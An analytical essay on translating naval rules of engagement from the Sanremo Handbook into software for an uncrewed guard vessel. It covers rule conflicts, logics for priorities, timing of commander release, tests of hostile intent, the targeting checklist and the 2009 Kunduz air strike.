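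Suppose armed men in a speedboat open fire on the supply ship's crew. Rule 11 C names the crew and permits deadly force to defend them. Rule 12 A forbids force to protect others. The checker reports a conflict between these two rules. It also reports one between 12 A and 20 A, because guarding the crew is part of the mission.

A competent drafter could easily produce this profile. Series 12 is compulsory, so the drafter had to choose something from it. The drafter may have thought that 11 C already covered the crew and picked 12 A to keep the vessel out of quarrels between passing fishing boats.

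The answer depends on whether the civilian crew are accompanying the Force. In a note at the head of the self-defence group, Cole and colleagues write that, for purposes of self-defence, the Force includes "persons accompanying the Force". Series 12 concerns only people who are not members of the Force, so if the crew are accompanying it, 12 A doesn't apply to them and the rules don't conflict. If they are merely working on a hired ship, they are "others", and one rule forbids what another permits.

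The Handbook does not define "accompanying". The Third Geneva Convention of 1949 uses a similar phrase in its list of people entitled to prisoner-of-war status. The list includes supply contractors among the civilians who accompany armed forces but gives merchant crews a separate entry, so a lawyer could use it to argue either way. The Convention also applies to armed conflict, and this example is set in peacetime.

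There is a good argument for defending the crew even if they are not accompanying the Force. The prompt in 11 C's blank gives "civilians" as an example of a group to name, so Cole and colleagues evidently expected some drafters to extend unit self-defence to them. A rule naming this crew is also more specific than a general ban. However, the Handbook warns that for some nations self-defence may not include defending another nation's citizens. A chartered ship often has a crew of several nationalities, so the answer could differ from one sailor to the next.

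The drafter can fix this by replacing 12 A with 12 C, which permits force to protect a specified group, and naming the crew there as well. The checker cannot make this change, because only the authority that grants the profile can decide whether to risk a fight over a civilian crew.

#### The camera and the 500-metre limit

Rules 31 A and 53 A can together leave the vessel stuck, although they do not contradict each other in the sense of the formula, since one is about identification and the other about movement. If the granting authority accepts a camera as visual means, the vessel can identify a craft lying still only at a range r ≤ 400 metres, but 53 A lets it approach the unidentified craft only while r ≥ 500 metres. No value of r satisfies both, so the vessel cannot come close enough to identify the craft unless it has already identified it.

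This also weakens rule 20 A. The guard vessel's only non-deadly force is pushing boats with its bow, which it cannot do from 500 metres away. Unless the other craft comes closer, the vessel can never use the non-deadly force that the profile permits.

A checker would not find any of this from the profile alone, because it also needs the camera's range, which depends on the equipment and the weather. If haze halves that range to 200 metres by the afternoon, a profile that was workable in the morning may fail, so the software would have to repeat the check during the patrol.

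The drafter could fix this by adding Rule 53 B, with a distance of 350 metres and the purpose of establishing identity. The vessel could then come close enough for its camera in clear weather. The navy could instead fit a longer lens, or the drafter could replace 31 A with 31 C and accept thermal imaging or other means of identification.

### Permission, prohibition and silence

It is safer to store one of three values for each action (permitted, prohibited or no rule) than a yes or no. Under the Handbook's restrictive default, an action with no rule is not permitted, but a missing rule and a prohibition can have different effects when other rules change.

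Rule 24 A, the ban on disabling fire, is needed to keep the general permission in 20 A from covering that action. The Handbook defines non-deadly force as force not intended or likely to cause death, and a few rounds into an outboard motor could meet that definition. Without 24 A, a program could reasonably treat disabling fire to accomplish the mission as permitted under 20 A. A checker that assumed the default would rule out disabling fire anyway might wrongly recommend deleting 24 A as redundant.

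Logicians distinguish an explicit permission, which an authority has granted, from the mere absence of a prohibition. The formula for permission, ¬O(¬a), captures only the absence of a prohibition. That is enough for sailing around the supply ship, because the default has an exception for navigation, but jamming the speedboat's radio needs explicit permission from a rule in series 130, on electronic warfare.

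The distinction also affects how the software handles new messages. If headquarters sends a prohibition on jamming, the software can add it because it contradicts nothing in the profile. If headquarters sends rule 60 A, which prohibits warnings, it contradicts the explicit permission in 60 B, so the software should ask whether the sender forgot to list 60 B among the cancelled rules.

### Which rule takes priority

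The simplest way to resolve overlaps is to give every prohibition priority over every permission, or the reverse. Neither works for this profile.

| Overlap | If prohibitions always win | If permissions always win | What the Handbook supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 C and 11 C with 24 A and 31 A | No disabling fire in self-defence, and no defence against an attacker the camera cannot identify | Both allowed | The permissions win |
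| 20 A with 24 A and 31 A | The bans hold | The bans do not limit non-deadly force for the mission | No stated answer, but the bans presumably hold |
| 11 C and 20 A with 12 A | Nobody may defend the civilian crew | The vessel may defend the crew | Depends on whether the crew accompany the Force |
| 53 B, if the drafter adds it, with 53 A | No approach to identify a craft | Approach allowed | No stated answer, but 53 B is presumably an exception |

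The Handbook gives a clear answer only for the first row. Only rules in groups 10 to 19 can limit self-defence, and 24 A and 31 A are outside those groups. Rule 11 C therefore overrides the ban on disabling fire, while the ban presumably overrides 20 A. A program needs the reason for firing as an input to determine whether the ban applies.

An improved version of the Handbook's scheme is

allowed(a) = (S(a) ∧ ¬F₁(a)) ∨ ((E(a) ∨ P(a)) ∧ ¬F(a)).

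S(a) means that action a is necessary and proportional self-defence, and F₁(a) means that a rule in groups 10 to 19 forbids it. E(a) and P(a) still stand for an exception and a permission, but F(a) now means that a rule forbids the action and no narrower permission, such as 53 B, exempts it. Self-defence is therefore subject only to the self-defence rules, while any other action needs a permission or an exception, and no ban may apply to it.

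Even this order of priority doesn't settle how far the guard vessel may pursue an attacker. Suppose the speedboat fires on the supply ship, retreats to 600 metres and turns for another run. Cole and colleagues include in self-defence the authority to pursue an attacker who still shows hostile intent, but say that ROE may limit how far the pursuit can go. They do not say that the limit must come from the self-defence rules in groups 10 to 19. If any rule can set the limit, 53 A might stop the guard vessel at 500 metres, but if only the self-defence rules can, the vessel may keep going.

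#### Deadly force and a ban on warning shots

Another of the Handbook's principles of priority is that ROE authorising deadly force also authorise "all lesser degrees of force permitted by law". This seems sensible, since a sailor who may kill an attacker should also be allowed to push one away. In logical form, permission for deadly force implies permission for every milder kind.

Suppose the Force Commander withdraws 23 C and issues 23 A, which prohibits warning shots, perhaps because a stray round might hit fishing boats nearby. The speedboat then attacks. Rule 11 C permits deadly force and, by the principle, anything less. Does that include a shot into the water ahead of the speedboat?

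The ban on warning shots in 23 A seems not to apply when the guard vessel is acting in self-defence, because series 23 covers only warning shots outside self-defence. On that reading, the vessel could fire warning shots before firing at its attackers. But the Handbook's appendix on escalating force in self-defence says that ROE may rule out some milder options, such as warning shots, but also that ROE do not limit the right of self-defence. If the drafter had read only the appendix and the programmer only the compendium, the code would not apply 23 A during an attack, although the drafter expected it to.

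Outside self-defence, the principle causes a different problem. If the profile contained 20 C, which permits deadly force to accomplish the mission, a literal program would infer permission for all lesser force. The ban in 23 A would then never have any effect, which is obviously not what the commander who issued it wanted. The programmer would need to give explicit bans priority over the inference, so that it only fills gaps in the profile.

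Alternatively, a warning shot may not be a degree of force at all, since the glossary defines it as a signal "not intended to cause damage or injury". On that view the principle never applied to warning shots, and if the ban on warning shots extended to self-defence, the vessel could fire at the speedboat's crew but not across its bow. This is the worst of the three results, and a program could reach it by following the definitions exactly.

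### Logics for exceptions and priorities

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, took its modern form in a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. It is good at exposing conflicts between rules. In its standard version, "permitted" means "not prohibited", so 11 C and 12 A contradict each other if the crew are outside the Force. Working around a conflict is harder, because in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. A program that reasoned this way could derive permission to sink the supply ship.

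Defeasible logic handles exceptions better. Each rule holds unless something defeats it, and the programmer can state which rules take priority over others. For example, "approach to 350 metres to establish identity" can override the general rule "do not approach within 500 metres" without creating a contradiction.

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, build this kind of reasoning into a language for autonomous machines. They designed its wording with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, and tried it on a firefighting drone and a robot that helps people dress. One of the drone's rules requires it to sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home, unless the temperature is above 35 °C, in which case it need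 do neither. Their tools translate such rules into a mathematical model of events in time. A program called a model checker then looks for conflicting and redundant rules and checks whether a model of the machine obeys the rest.

Several features of the language fit ROE well. Constants can stay open until deployment, much like SPECIFY blanks. "Unless" clauses state exceptions, "within" clauses set deadlines, and an "otherwise" clause gives the machine an alternative if it misses a deadline.

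Permissions fit less well, because each rule states what must or must not happen after some event. A careless translation of 23 C might read "when InstructionIgnored then FireWarningShot within 30 seconds", which turns a permission into a duty to shoot. A better version is "when InstructionIgnored then not FireWarningShot within 1 minutes unless released", which forbids the shot unless the commander has released the rule, and even then lets the vessel hold its fire. The programmer would also need to make the vessel check for a release throughout the minute, not only at the start.

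The language represents facts about the world as "measures", values that the machine can obtain on request. (These are unrelated to ROE measures.) A programmer could declare a true-or-false measure named crewAccompaniesForce and use it to resolve the conflict between 11 C and 12 A. The checker might then pass the rules as consistent, even though nobody has decided what the value should be.

Policy languages come from computer security, where they control who may open which file. XACML, a widely known standard, can return "permit", "deny" or "not applicable", which match the three values a profile needs. It also lets the programmer choose how to combine rules that disagree, for example by letting any denial override a permission. But no single combining method suits the guard vessel, because the ban on disabling fire must override the mission rule but not self-defence. The programmer would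 have to put the self-defence rules in a separate set and evaluate them first.

Defeasible rules probably suit the profile best, and deontic logic is useful for finding conflicts beforehand. But none of these methods supplies the priorities, and the Handbook states only some of them.

### Sixty-seven seconds to release a rule

Retention adds a time limit to the problem. The speedboat appears 1,500 metres away and heads straight for the guard vessel at 15 metres a second, or about 29 knots. The guard vessel is lying still between it and the supply ship. The speedboat will reach the 500-metre line after

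(1,500 − 500) / 15 ≈ 67 seconds.

The Force Commander must release rule 23 C within that time if a warning shot is to enforce the instruction to stay 500 metres away. The commander does not get all 67 seconds. With some invented but plausible delays, the calculation looks like this:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Confirm the radar track and broadcast the instruction | 10 |
| Wait to see whether the speedboat complies | 15 |
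| Send the request and receive the answer | 6 |
| Aim and fire | 5 |
| Let the speedboat's driver react and turn away | 10 |
| Total | 46 |

That leaves the commander about 21 seconds to read the request, check the radar picture and decide. If the vessel sends the request at the same time as it broadcasts the instruction, the commander also has the 15 seconds of waiting, for a total of about 36. The drawback is that the commander gets a request every time a fisherman is slow to answer the radio.

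Speed and distance matter more than the order of the steps. At 30 metres a second the speedboat reaches the line in 33 seconds, which is less than the other steps take, so under the original order the commander has no time at all. Detecting the speedboat earlier helps a great deal. To give the commander a full minute at the original speed, the vessel needs to start the process at

500 + 15 × (60 + 46) = 2,090 metres.

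The commander could instead release 23 C in advance for a set period or area, as the Handbook allows. The vessel could then fire a warning shot without further approval, provided the craft had ignored the instruction. This solves the timing problem but defeats much of the purpose of retention, because the commander would be deciding about every boat that might come near during the night, before seeing any of them.

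The US Coast Guard made a similar choice for its crewed boats in 2025. Murray (2025) reports in *Change to Surface Use of Force (SUF) rules* that coxswains chasing a boat that refused to stop previously needed a flag officer's permission to move from warnings to force. In March 2025, the service's acting head delegated that authority to commanding officers and to the coxswains themselves. That month, a coxswain off Point Loma, California, used it to have a crew member shoot out the engine of a fleeing boat with eight people aboard. The coxswain told Murray that the change had made the pursuit "a lot quicker and more effective".

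Murray writes for the Coast Guard's own news site and doesn't say how long permission used to take, so we can't tell from the article how much time the change saved. The article also concerns law enforcement, where the usual aim is to stop a boat and arrest the people in it. But it does show that the Coast Guard decided permission from above was too slow for small fast boats, even with a trained person at the scene. The Coast Guard delegated the decision to people it had trained to judge each step, whereas advance release to the guard vessel would delegate it to a program.

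If no answer arrives in time, 23 C stays unavailable and the vessel must do something else, such as repeating its warnings under 60 B or moving to stay between the speedboat and the supply ship. A programmer should write this fallback explicitly, since a system that treated a lost radio link as consent would defeat the purpose of retaining the rule.

The vessel also does not need the commander's release if the speedboat turns out to be attacking, because series 23 does not govern warning shots in self-defence. The legal basis for the same shot can therefore change during the 67 seconds, but the profile contains no distance or speed that marks the change.

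### What the code cannot settle

#### Being approached

Once the speedboat is 499 metres away, it is unclear whether the guard vessel has broken rule 53 A. The rule prohibits "approaching", and the guard vessel has not moved. But the stated purpose of series 53 is to regulate units' positions relative to other forces, which suggests that the distance itself matters and the vessel should back away.

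The two readings need different code. If only position matters, the program tests whether the range is below 500 metres. If approaching matters, it must also test whether the guard vessel's own movement is closing the gap. Let w be the guard vessel's velocity and u the unit vector pointing from the vessel to the speedboat. The vessel is approaching if w · u > 0, meaning that some part of its own motion is towards the speedboat. Radar that reports only how fast the range is shrinking isn't enough for this test, because that figure combines the movement of both craft.

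Under the position reading, the guard vessel would have to retreat and leave the supply ship exposed, and it would still break the rule unless it could match the speedboat's 15 metres a second. The approaching reading is closer to the words of 53 A and lets the vessel hold its ground. It also partly solves the problem with the camera, because the speedboat comes within 400 metres by itself after about 73 seconds. It would then be less than 27 seconds from the guard vessel.

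#### Identification in peacetime

Series 31 belongs to a group headed "Targeting in armed conflict", and this operation takes place in peacetime. If the heading limits the series to armed conflict, rule 31 A has no effect here, and the guard vessel need not identify anyone visually before pushing them aside. The conflict with the 500-metre limit would also disappear.

The evidence on whether series 31 applies outside armed conflict is mixed. Its stated purpose is to regulate identification when "using force against a target", with no mention of armed conflict, and the Handbook's list of series to consider for air operations includes it without that restriction. But the list for maritime operations omits it, and the group heading is the only direct statement of when the series applies. A drafter who put 31 A into a peacetime profile presumably intended it to have an effect, so a cautious programmer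 would enforce it. A checker could at least flag the mismatch between the heading and the type of operation and prompt a person to confirm.

Even if the series does apply, it has little effect in this profile. It does not cover self-defence, and a warning shot is arguably not force against a target, so it would affect only non-deadly force under 20 A.

#### Whether an empty vessel can defend itself

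Rule 10 C permits force in individual self-defence, which the Handbook defines as the right of an individual to defend "himself or herself", but the guard vessel has nobody aboard. The US standing rules of engagement, issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, similarly give unit self-defence to unit commanders and individual self-defence to military members. A machine is neither, so 10 C probably gives the guard vessel no permission to use force. The profile still needs a rule from series 10 because the series is compulsory, but the rule may serve no purpose in the program.

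Unit self-defence is a better candidate. A commander ashore has the right to defend the unit, and the guard vessel is arguably part of it. The Handbook's glossary supports this by including the defence of property in its general definition of self-defence. But its notes to series 10 and 11 treat the defence of property as self-defence where people are in danger, and refer drafters to series 40 for other cases. If the speedboat's crew try to steal the guard vessel when the supply ship is far away, nobody's life is at risk. Under the notes, this is protection of property, and the profile has no rule from series 40.

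The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, a commentary on the 2022 US naval manual, explains that an uncrewed vessel can be a warship without a crew or commanding officer aboard. Warship status would give the guard vessel the navigation rights of a crewed ship, but would not determine whether it can act in self-defence.

The vessel's legal status affects the rest of the program. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* reports that legal scholars still debate whether an uncrewed platform is a vessel. A state that did not regard the guard vessel as a ship could not rely on the default's exception for navigation, so its programmers would need a rule permitting the vessel to be where it is. A US guard vessel counts as a ship under the naval manual, so the exception applies.

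A drafter can avoid the argument over self-defence by adding a rule from series 40. Rule 40 B would permit non-deadly force to protect property belonging to the Force, and 40 C would permit deadly force. To choose between them, the drafter has to decide whether a navy should kill people to protect an uncrewed vessel, since the other ten rules don't settle this.

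## The Handbook's guidance annexes: hostile intent, escalation of force and targeting

International law may already narrow the choice between rules 40 B and 40 C, though a programmer would not learn this from the wording of 40 C. In *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations*, Carswell (2014), a former military lawyer who worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that where human rights law applies, forces may shoot to kill only when they cannot protect life in any other way. He finds it hard to reconcile this with rules that permit deadly force in peacetime merely to protect property.

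A lot of a rule's meaning lies outside its numbered sentence, much of it in Cole and colleagues' three appendices of guidance on hostile intent, escalation of force in self-defence, and targeting. The appendices have no rule numbers, and the specimen messages do not repeat the guidance.

Carswell divides rules on force against people into two types. Conduct-based rules permit force because of what a person is doing, such as attacking or being about to attack. Status-based rules permit force because a person belongs to the enemy's fighting forces, and they apply only in armed conflict. Rules 10 C and 11 C are conduct-based, and the appendices on hostile intent and escalation explain how to apply them. The targeting appendix mostly concerns status-based rules such as 30 A, which permits attacks on declared hostile forces.

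### The test for hostile intent

Rule 11 C permits force in "unit self-defence", which the glossary defines as defence against a hostile act or hostile intent. The rule itself does not mention hostile intent, and only the appendix explains how to recognise it.

Cole and colleagues define hostile intent as the threat of an imminent use of force. To identify it, a unit has to find both the capability and the intention to attack. A passing foreign frigate has the capability but usually not the intention, while an angry fishing crew may intend to attack but have no weapons. The unit's belief that an attack is imminent must be reasonable given everything it knows at the time, including intelligence and the political situation.

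The appendix has seven examples of conduct that may show hostile intent, depending on the circumstances:

- aiming or directing weapons
- adopting an attack profile, meaning a course and speed that suit an attack
- closing within weapon release range
- illuminating a unit with radar or a laser designator
- passing targeting information
- laying naval mines or preparing to
- failing to respond to queries, warnings and other tests

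It also states that there is "no checklist of indicators" that can settle the question conclusively.

A programmer might still be tempted to turn the list into a score. Let zᵢ be 1 if the other craft shows the i-th sign and 0 if it does not, let wᵢ be the weight of that sign, and treat the craft as hostile if

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₇z₇ ≥ T,

where T is a threshold. This looks much like the count of identification means in rule 31 C. But in 31 C the drafter chooses the number and the count is the rule. Here, a score would turn signs that may show hostile intent into a formula that proves it.

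Suppose the speedboat heads straight for the guard vessel, comes within rifle range and ignores the radio. A fisherman hurrying home with a broken radio could show the same three signs. If every sign has a weight of 1, a threshold of 3 classifies both boats as hostile, while a threshold of 4 clears both, even if the speedboat carries attackers who hide their rifles until the last moment. Different weights would not help, because the boats' signs are identical. The list leaves out facts that might distinguish them, such as whether the boat comes past every evening.

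Adding up points for each sign also weakens the requirement to show both capability and intention. A frigate that comes close with its radar on could score enough points on capability alone.

A statistical model that used far more than seven facts would avoid some of these problems. It could estimate the probability of an attack from the boat's history, the local traffic and the latest intelligence. The programmer would still have to decide how high the probability must be for the belief to be reasonable, and the Handbook gives no figure.

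#### Signs that are also tests

Cole and colleagues recommend that forces test a suspicious craft's intentions if they have time. They can query or warn it by voice, use visual or noise signals, put up physical barriers, or change course to see whether it follows. They can also illuminate it with fire-control radar (which tracks a target closely enough to aim a weapon) or fire warning shots.

Radar illumination is both a sign of hostile intent and a way to test for it. Suppose two uncrewed vessels from different navies meet, and one illuminates the other to test its intent. The second vessel's program records this as a sign of hostile intent and illuminates the first vessel in return. Both programs have now recorded a sign of hostile intent, although neither navy wanted a fight. Human crews can make the same mistake, but an officer may remember which ship illuminated the other first. A programmer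 could tell the software to ignore any illumination that follows its own, but then it would also ignore illumination from a real attacker preparing to fire.

The last sign on the list is also a problem. A fishing boat probably has no equipment to detect fire-control radar, so it cannot respond to this test, and a simple program would treat the lack of response as evidence of hostile intent. The software would need to record whether the other craft could have detected the radar.

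The numbered rules may also forbid a test that the appendix recommends. A ship needs permission under rule 63 E to use fire-control radar, or under 60 D to use it as a warning. The guard vessel has neither permission, so the restrictive default forbids the radar test unless the general permission for warnings in 60 B covers it.

Warning shots are an even more awkward test of hostile intent. The guard vessel needs the Force Commander's release of 23 C unless it is defending itself, and a crew firing a shot as a test does not yet know whether this is self-defence. A cautious programmer would require the release until someone has found hostile intent, so the test would be unavailable in many of the cases where it would be most useful.

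### Four armies' use of the phrase in Afghanistan

Trained people also disagree about what counts as hostile intent. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, compared how American, French, German and British forces applied self-defence and hostile intent in Afghanistan. It drew on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers. Interviewees typically discussed five situations, and their answers differed widely.

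| Could troops fire on... | US | France | Germany, from mid-2009 | UK, for most of the time after mid-2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| someone about to fire | Yes | Most said no | Yes | No |
| a man who had just fired and dropped his weapon | Yes | No, unless he was moving to a new position | About half said yes | No |
| a man with a heavy weapon | If he was preparing to use it or the setting showed a threat | No | Doubtful, as he might be Afghan police | No |
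| someone who seemed to be planting a bomb | Yes, with reason to think it was a bomb | Only with specific authorisation | In theory, but they were rarely sure enough | No |
| an unarmed man who seemed to be reporting their position | Yes, if the threat was clear | Only with specific authorisation | No | No |

The NATO-led force had common definitions of hostile act and hostile intent, but its members had different legal bases for using force, so different wording does not explain all of this. American forces treat hostile intent as a trigger for self-defence, and under their rules "imminent" does not have to mean "immediate". The three European states base a soldier's self-defence on domestic criminal law, which requires an attack to be under way or about to happen. For them, firing in response to hostile intent was offensive force, which needed authority from the ROE. One German commander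 gave the example of a known bomb-maker whose bomb could not reach any troops for several days. The commander said the Americans would consider the bomb-maker a lawful target and the Germans would not.

The British answers show how much depended on that authority. Soldiers who served before mid-2007 could generally fire in most of the five situations. Britain then put its forces on peacekeeping rules, with no change to its self-defence law, and soldiers who served after that could fire in none of the five, except during a short period in 2009 or with special permission.

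A British training slide that Gaston reproduces shows what could go wrong in software. It gives rule 421 as permission to attack anyone showing hostile intent "not constituting an imminent attack". In the Sanremo Handbook, hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack. Let M mean that an attack is imminent. The Handbook's definition requires M, and rule 421 requires ¬M, so a program that used the Handbook's definition to apply rule 421 would need

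M ∧ ¬M,

which is never true. Nobody could ever use the rule. An encoded profile therefore has to include the definitions that its drafters had in mind. That may be difficult to arrange, because the definition of imminence in ROE is normally classified, according to Carswell. The phrase "imminent threat" was also at the centre of the dispute over the Kunduz air strike of 2009.

Gaston found interviewees partly through personal contacts, who then recommended others. Twenty-nine of the interviews came from an earlier project that focused on American practice. The sample is therefore a poor guide to how common each view was. Many answers also rely on soldiers' memories of events years earlier. The evidence is stronger for the main contrast between American and European practice, which military lawyers from several countries described and the published American definition supports.

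The interviews also show why fixed weights for signs of hostility would be unreliable. Early in the Iraq war, American troops often assumed that a man digging beside a road at night was planting a bomb. They later learned that farmers dug at night to avoid the heat. A US military lawyer estimated that perhaps a third of people would once have seen this as hostile, and that by 2012 nobody did. In a case from a military study, four women were gathering grass when a platoon commander mistook their sickles for weapons, and troops killed the women with an anti-tank missile.

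Soldiers' judgments also depended on the information available to them. American units more often had intercepted calls and live translation, which could show whether a man on a phone was directing an attack or calling home. Two vessels with the same profile and code could similarly produce different conclusions if only one received intelligence reports.

### Escalation of force

A unit that has found hostile intent must still decide how much force to use. Cole and colleagues advise it to choose the least harmful option available. The options often include presence, spoken and visual warnings (including showing weapons), soft physical pressure, hard physical pressure, non-lethal weapons such as batons, and lethal weapons such as firearms.

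It would be easy to program this list as a ladder and make the vessel climb one rung at a time. But force must be graduated only "when time and circumstances permit", and a unit may skip any alternative that it judges insufficient. The guidance is closer to this: among the available options, choose the least harmful option o for which

P(o stops the attack in time) ≥ q.

The Handbook gives no value for q. It warns that a person may face legal consequences for using an excessive option when a milder one "could reasonably have achieved the aim", and a court would have to decide what was reasonable.

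The time available is somewhat easier to calculate. When the speedboat is 500 metres away and closing at 15 metres a second, it will reach the guard vessel in about 33 seconds. With the same invented delays as before, a spoken warning and a wait for the answer take 25 seconds, and aiming and firing take another 5. The guard vessel therefore has time to give a spoken warning but not to fire a warning shot as well, because the shot and the driver's reaction would add 15 seconds.

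That calculation assumes that the speedboat has to reach the guard vessel to do harm. If the speedboat's crew have rifles accurate at 300 metres, they will be in range after 13 seconds, which leaves no time even for the spoken warning. The program cannot calculate the time available until a person or another part of the software has estimated what weapons the attackers have.

"Circumstances" is harder to define. It could include darkness, engine noise, bystanders, or a language that the other crew does not speak.

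The guard vessel's equipment also leaves a large gap in the ladder between pushing with its bow and firing its machine gun. Pushing is milder, but it brings the vessel into contact with the speedboat, which is what the attackers want if their boat is full of explosives.

Forces with similar legal standards also differ over how much force is necessary. A journalist who had patrolled with American and British troops in Afghanistan told Gaston about two bullets that flew over a group of US Marines in 2011. The Marines responded with grenades and heavy machine guns. The journalist thought British troops would have taken cover, used smoke and tried to get back to base. Gaston found it difficult to say whether the American standard permits such responses or whether soldiers had misjudged the situation.

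### The targeting checklist

The third appendix looks the most like a program, because it ends with a model checklist of eleven steps, the first ten of which each have a yes-or-no question. The table sorts these questions into look-ups, which a program can answer from stored data; factual estimates, which need evidence or a forecast; and value judgements, which also need someone to decide what matters more.

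| Step | Question | Branch | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do the ROE or orders authorise the attack? | If no, stop | Look-up |
| 2 | Is the target on a no-strike or restricted list? | If yes, stop | Look-up |
| 3 | Does it make an effective contribution to enemy military action? | If no, stop | Factual estimate |
| 4 | Would destroying or neutralising it now offer a definite military advantage? | If no, stop | Factual estimate |
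| 5 | Do planners expect incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects? | If no, go to 11 | Factual estimate |
| 6 | Do the targeting directive and ROE permit such harm? | If no, stop | Look-up |
| 7 | Does another target offer the same advantage with less risk of such harm? | If yes, return to 1 with that target | Estimate and value judgement |
| 8 | Have planners taken all feasible precautions? | If no, take them and ask again | Value judgement |
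| 9 | Where circumstances permit, have civilians had an effective warning? | If no, warn them and go on | Look-up and value judgement |
| 10 | Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage? | If yes, stop | Value judgement |
| 11 | None: the attack is permitted | Keep monitoring, and reassess if circumstances change | Outcome |

Even the look-ups depend on text outside the rules. Rule 30 A permits attacks on declared hostile forces, but under the appendix nobody may carry out an attack without a series 20 rule that permits deadly force. This requirement does not appear in rule 30 A, so a program that checks the profile only for that rule might wrongly answer yes at step 1.

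A look-up can also hide an earlier judgement. Carswell explains that a board of officers normally decides which individuals to put on a target list. If a person's membership of an armed group is unclear, the ICRC's proposed test is whether that person has a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role in the fighting. The board must decide this from incomplete intelligence. A program that finds a name on the list repeats the board's decision, which may be out of date.

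Step 5 needs particular care because planners who expect no harm to civilians go straight to step 11, skipping the questions about precautions, warnings and excessive harm. A wrong estimate at this step therefore removes most of the protection for civilians. No step requires planners to confirm that the target is what they think it is, so that check has to come from series 31 or other procedures.

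Deciding what is "feasible" in step 8 involves a choice about who should bear the risk. In 1999, NATO aircraft over Kosovo and Serbia flew high enough to avoid surface-to-air missiles, and critics asked whether flying lower would have protected civilians better. Carswell thinks neither side had an irrefutable case, because they disagreed about how to weigh aircrew and aircraft against civilian lives, a question that more data about missile ranges would not have settled.

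The same difficulty is clearer in step 10, because deaths and military advantage have no common unit. Formal models of proportionality, such as the "ethical governor" of 2009, have to supply one. A commander can instead set a stricter limit, such as Cole and colleagues' example of a ban on attacks that planners expect to kill or injure more than a specified number of people. A program with an estimate of the casualties can apply that limit without weighing them against military advantage. But an attack below the limit could still be excessive if the target has little military value, so step 10 is still needed.

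The checklist also gives a wrong result if a program follows it literally. At step 9, planners who have given no warning must issue one before they proceed, even if they withheld it because it would have let the enemy escape. This happens because the phrase "where circumstances permit" is in the question but not in the instruction that follows. A programmer would need to add a third answer, "circumstances do not permit".

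Reaching step 11 also does not mean that anyone should attack. Carswell describes an unarmed child who sits outside a base and phones bombers whenever a convoy leaves. In an armed conflict, the child very probably counts as taking a direct part in hostilities, so the legal starting point is that soldiers may use lethal force. If they could easily detain the child, no sensible commander would order an attack. The ICRC has proposed that forces should not kill when there is manifestly no need to, but whether the law already requires this is disputed. The checklist does not include a question about whether capture is possible.

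### Leaving the judgement to people

A programmer could reply that software can enforce the guidance without making these judgements itself. It could pause until a person supplies an answer, show a person what the sensors have detected and request a decision, or stop whenever a condition is not met.

Requiring an answer suits planned attacks, because a targeting board usually has time to discuss them. Steps 7 to 10 could each be a field that a named officer must complete, and each answer could expire so that the officer has to review it if the attack is delayed. But the officer may enter only a conclusion. A UN investigator told Gaston that by 2012 the claim that a civilian had shown hostile intent had become a "very convenient excuse" that often removed the need for much investigation. The form should also require the officer to record the signs they relied on, the tests the unit tried and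 the response to each.

Asking a person during an encounter takes time that a unit may not have. In late 2011, a British patrol in Helmand was pinned down by fire from a compound that might have had civilians inside. Headquarters would not authorise the patrol to fire back until a helicopter had sent video. The delay may have protected civilians, but the patrol stayed under fire while it waited. The person who answers also has to apply the right country's rules, since an American and a German lawyer could interpret the same picture differently.

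Stopping is the easiest of the three to program, and even a score can be useful for it. A commander may always narrow a permission to attack, so software could block attacks on anyone who had shown none of the seven signs, although this would be stricter than the rule requires. Letting the software attack whenever the score was high enough could exceed what the rule permits.

Self-defence is different because only rules in groups 10 to 19 can limit it, and some nations treat unit self-defence as a duty. A programmer therefore has no authority to add such a limit to rule 11 C. The drafter could instead use 11 A, which permits force in unit self-defence "except as follows" and leaves a blank for the exceptions. The exception could cover any craft that has shown none of the listed signs. But an attacker in a fishing boat with a bomb below deck might drift up to the supply ship without showing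 any of them, and the authority that granted 11 A would have to accept that risk on the crew's behalf.

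## The Kunduz air strike, 2009: which numbered rule applied

On the night of 3 to 4 September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander at Kunduz in northern Afghanistan, ordered two American fighter aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The bombs killed Taliban fighters and civilians. Klein's troops belonged to the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), which had its own numbered rules of engagement. People made every judgement themselves that night, and it is still disputed which rule they were applying.

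The most detailed public chronology is in *Ermittlungsverfahren gegen Oberst Klein und Hauptfeldwebel W* (Generalbundesanwalt, 2010), the note with which Germany's federal prosecutor closed the criminal case. A committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, also investigated the strike for almost two years. *Der Luftangriff bei Kunduz* (Fischer-Lescano and Kommer, 2011), a critical legal opinion, draws on the committee's final report and disputes several of the prosecutor's factual findings.

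### The night of 3 to 4 September

At about 15:30 on 3 September, a small group of Taliban seized the tankers south of the city of Kunduz. They killed one driver and made the other drive. At about 18:15 both tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz river, about 7 km from the German camp. The hijackers phoned other fighters for help, and Taliban leaders went to a village mosque to demand help from the residents. Villagers, some from more than 10 km away, came with fuel cans.

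Klein heard about the hijacking at about 20:30. That evening a B-1 bomber was looking for a German lorry that his troops had abandoned after an ambush. When the crew found it, Klein decided not to bomb it because a building was 65 metres away. He then sent the bomber to look for the tankers, and it found them at about 00:15. Military investigators later estimated that about 100 people were on the sandbank at that time.

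Klein watched the aircraft's video in the command post of Task Force 47, a German special forces unit with better equipment than his own headquarters. An intelligence captain, a record-keeper and the sergeant who directed the aircraft were with him. The sergeant estimated that up to 70 people were there, and told Klein that the bomber's crew had identified rifles and anti-tank weapons. According to Fischer-Lescano and Kommer, the crew had not identified any weapons and could not tell them from logs or fuel cans.

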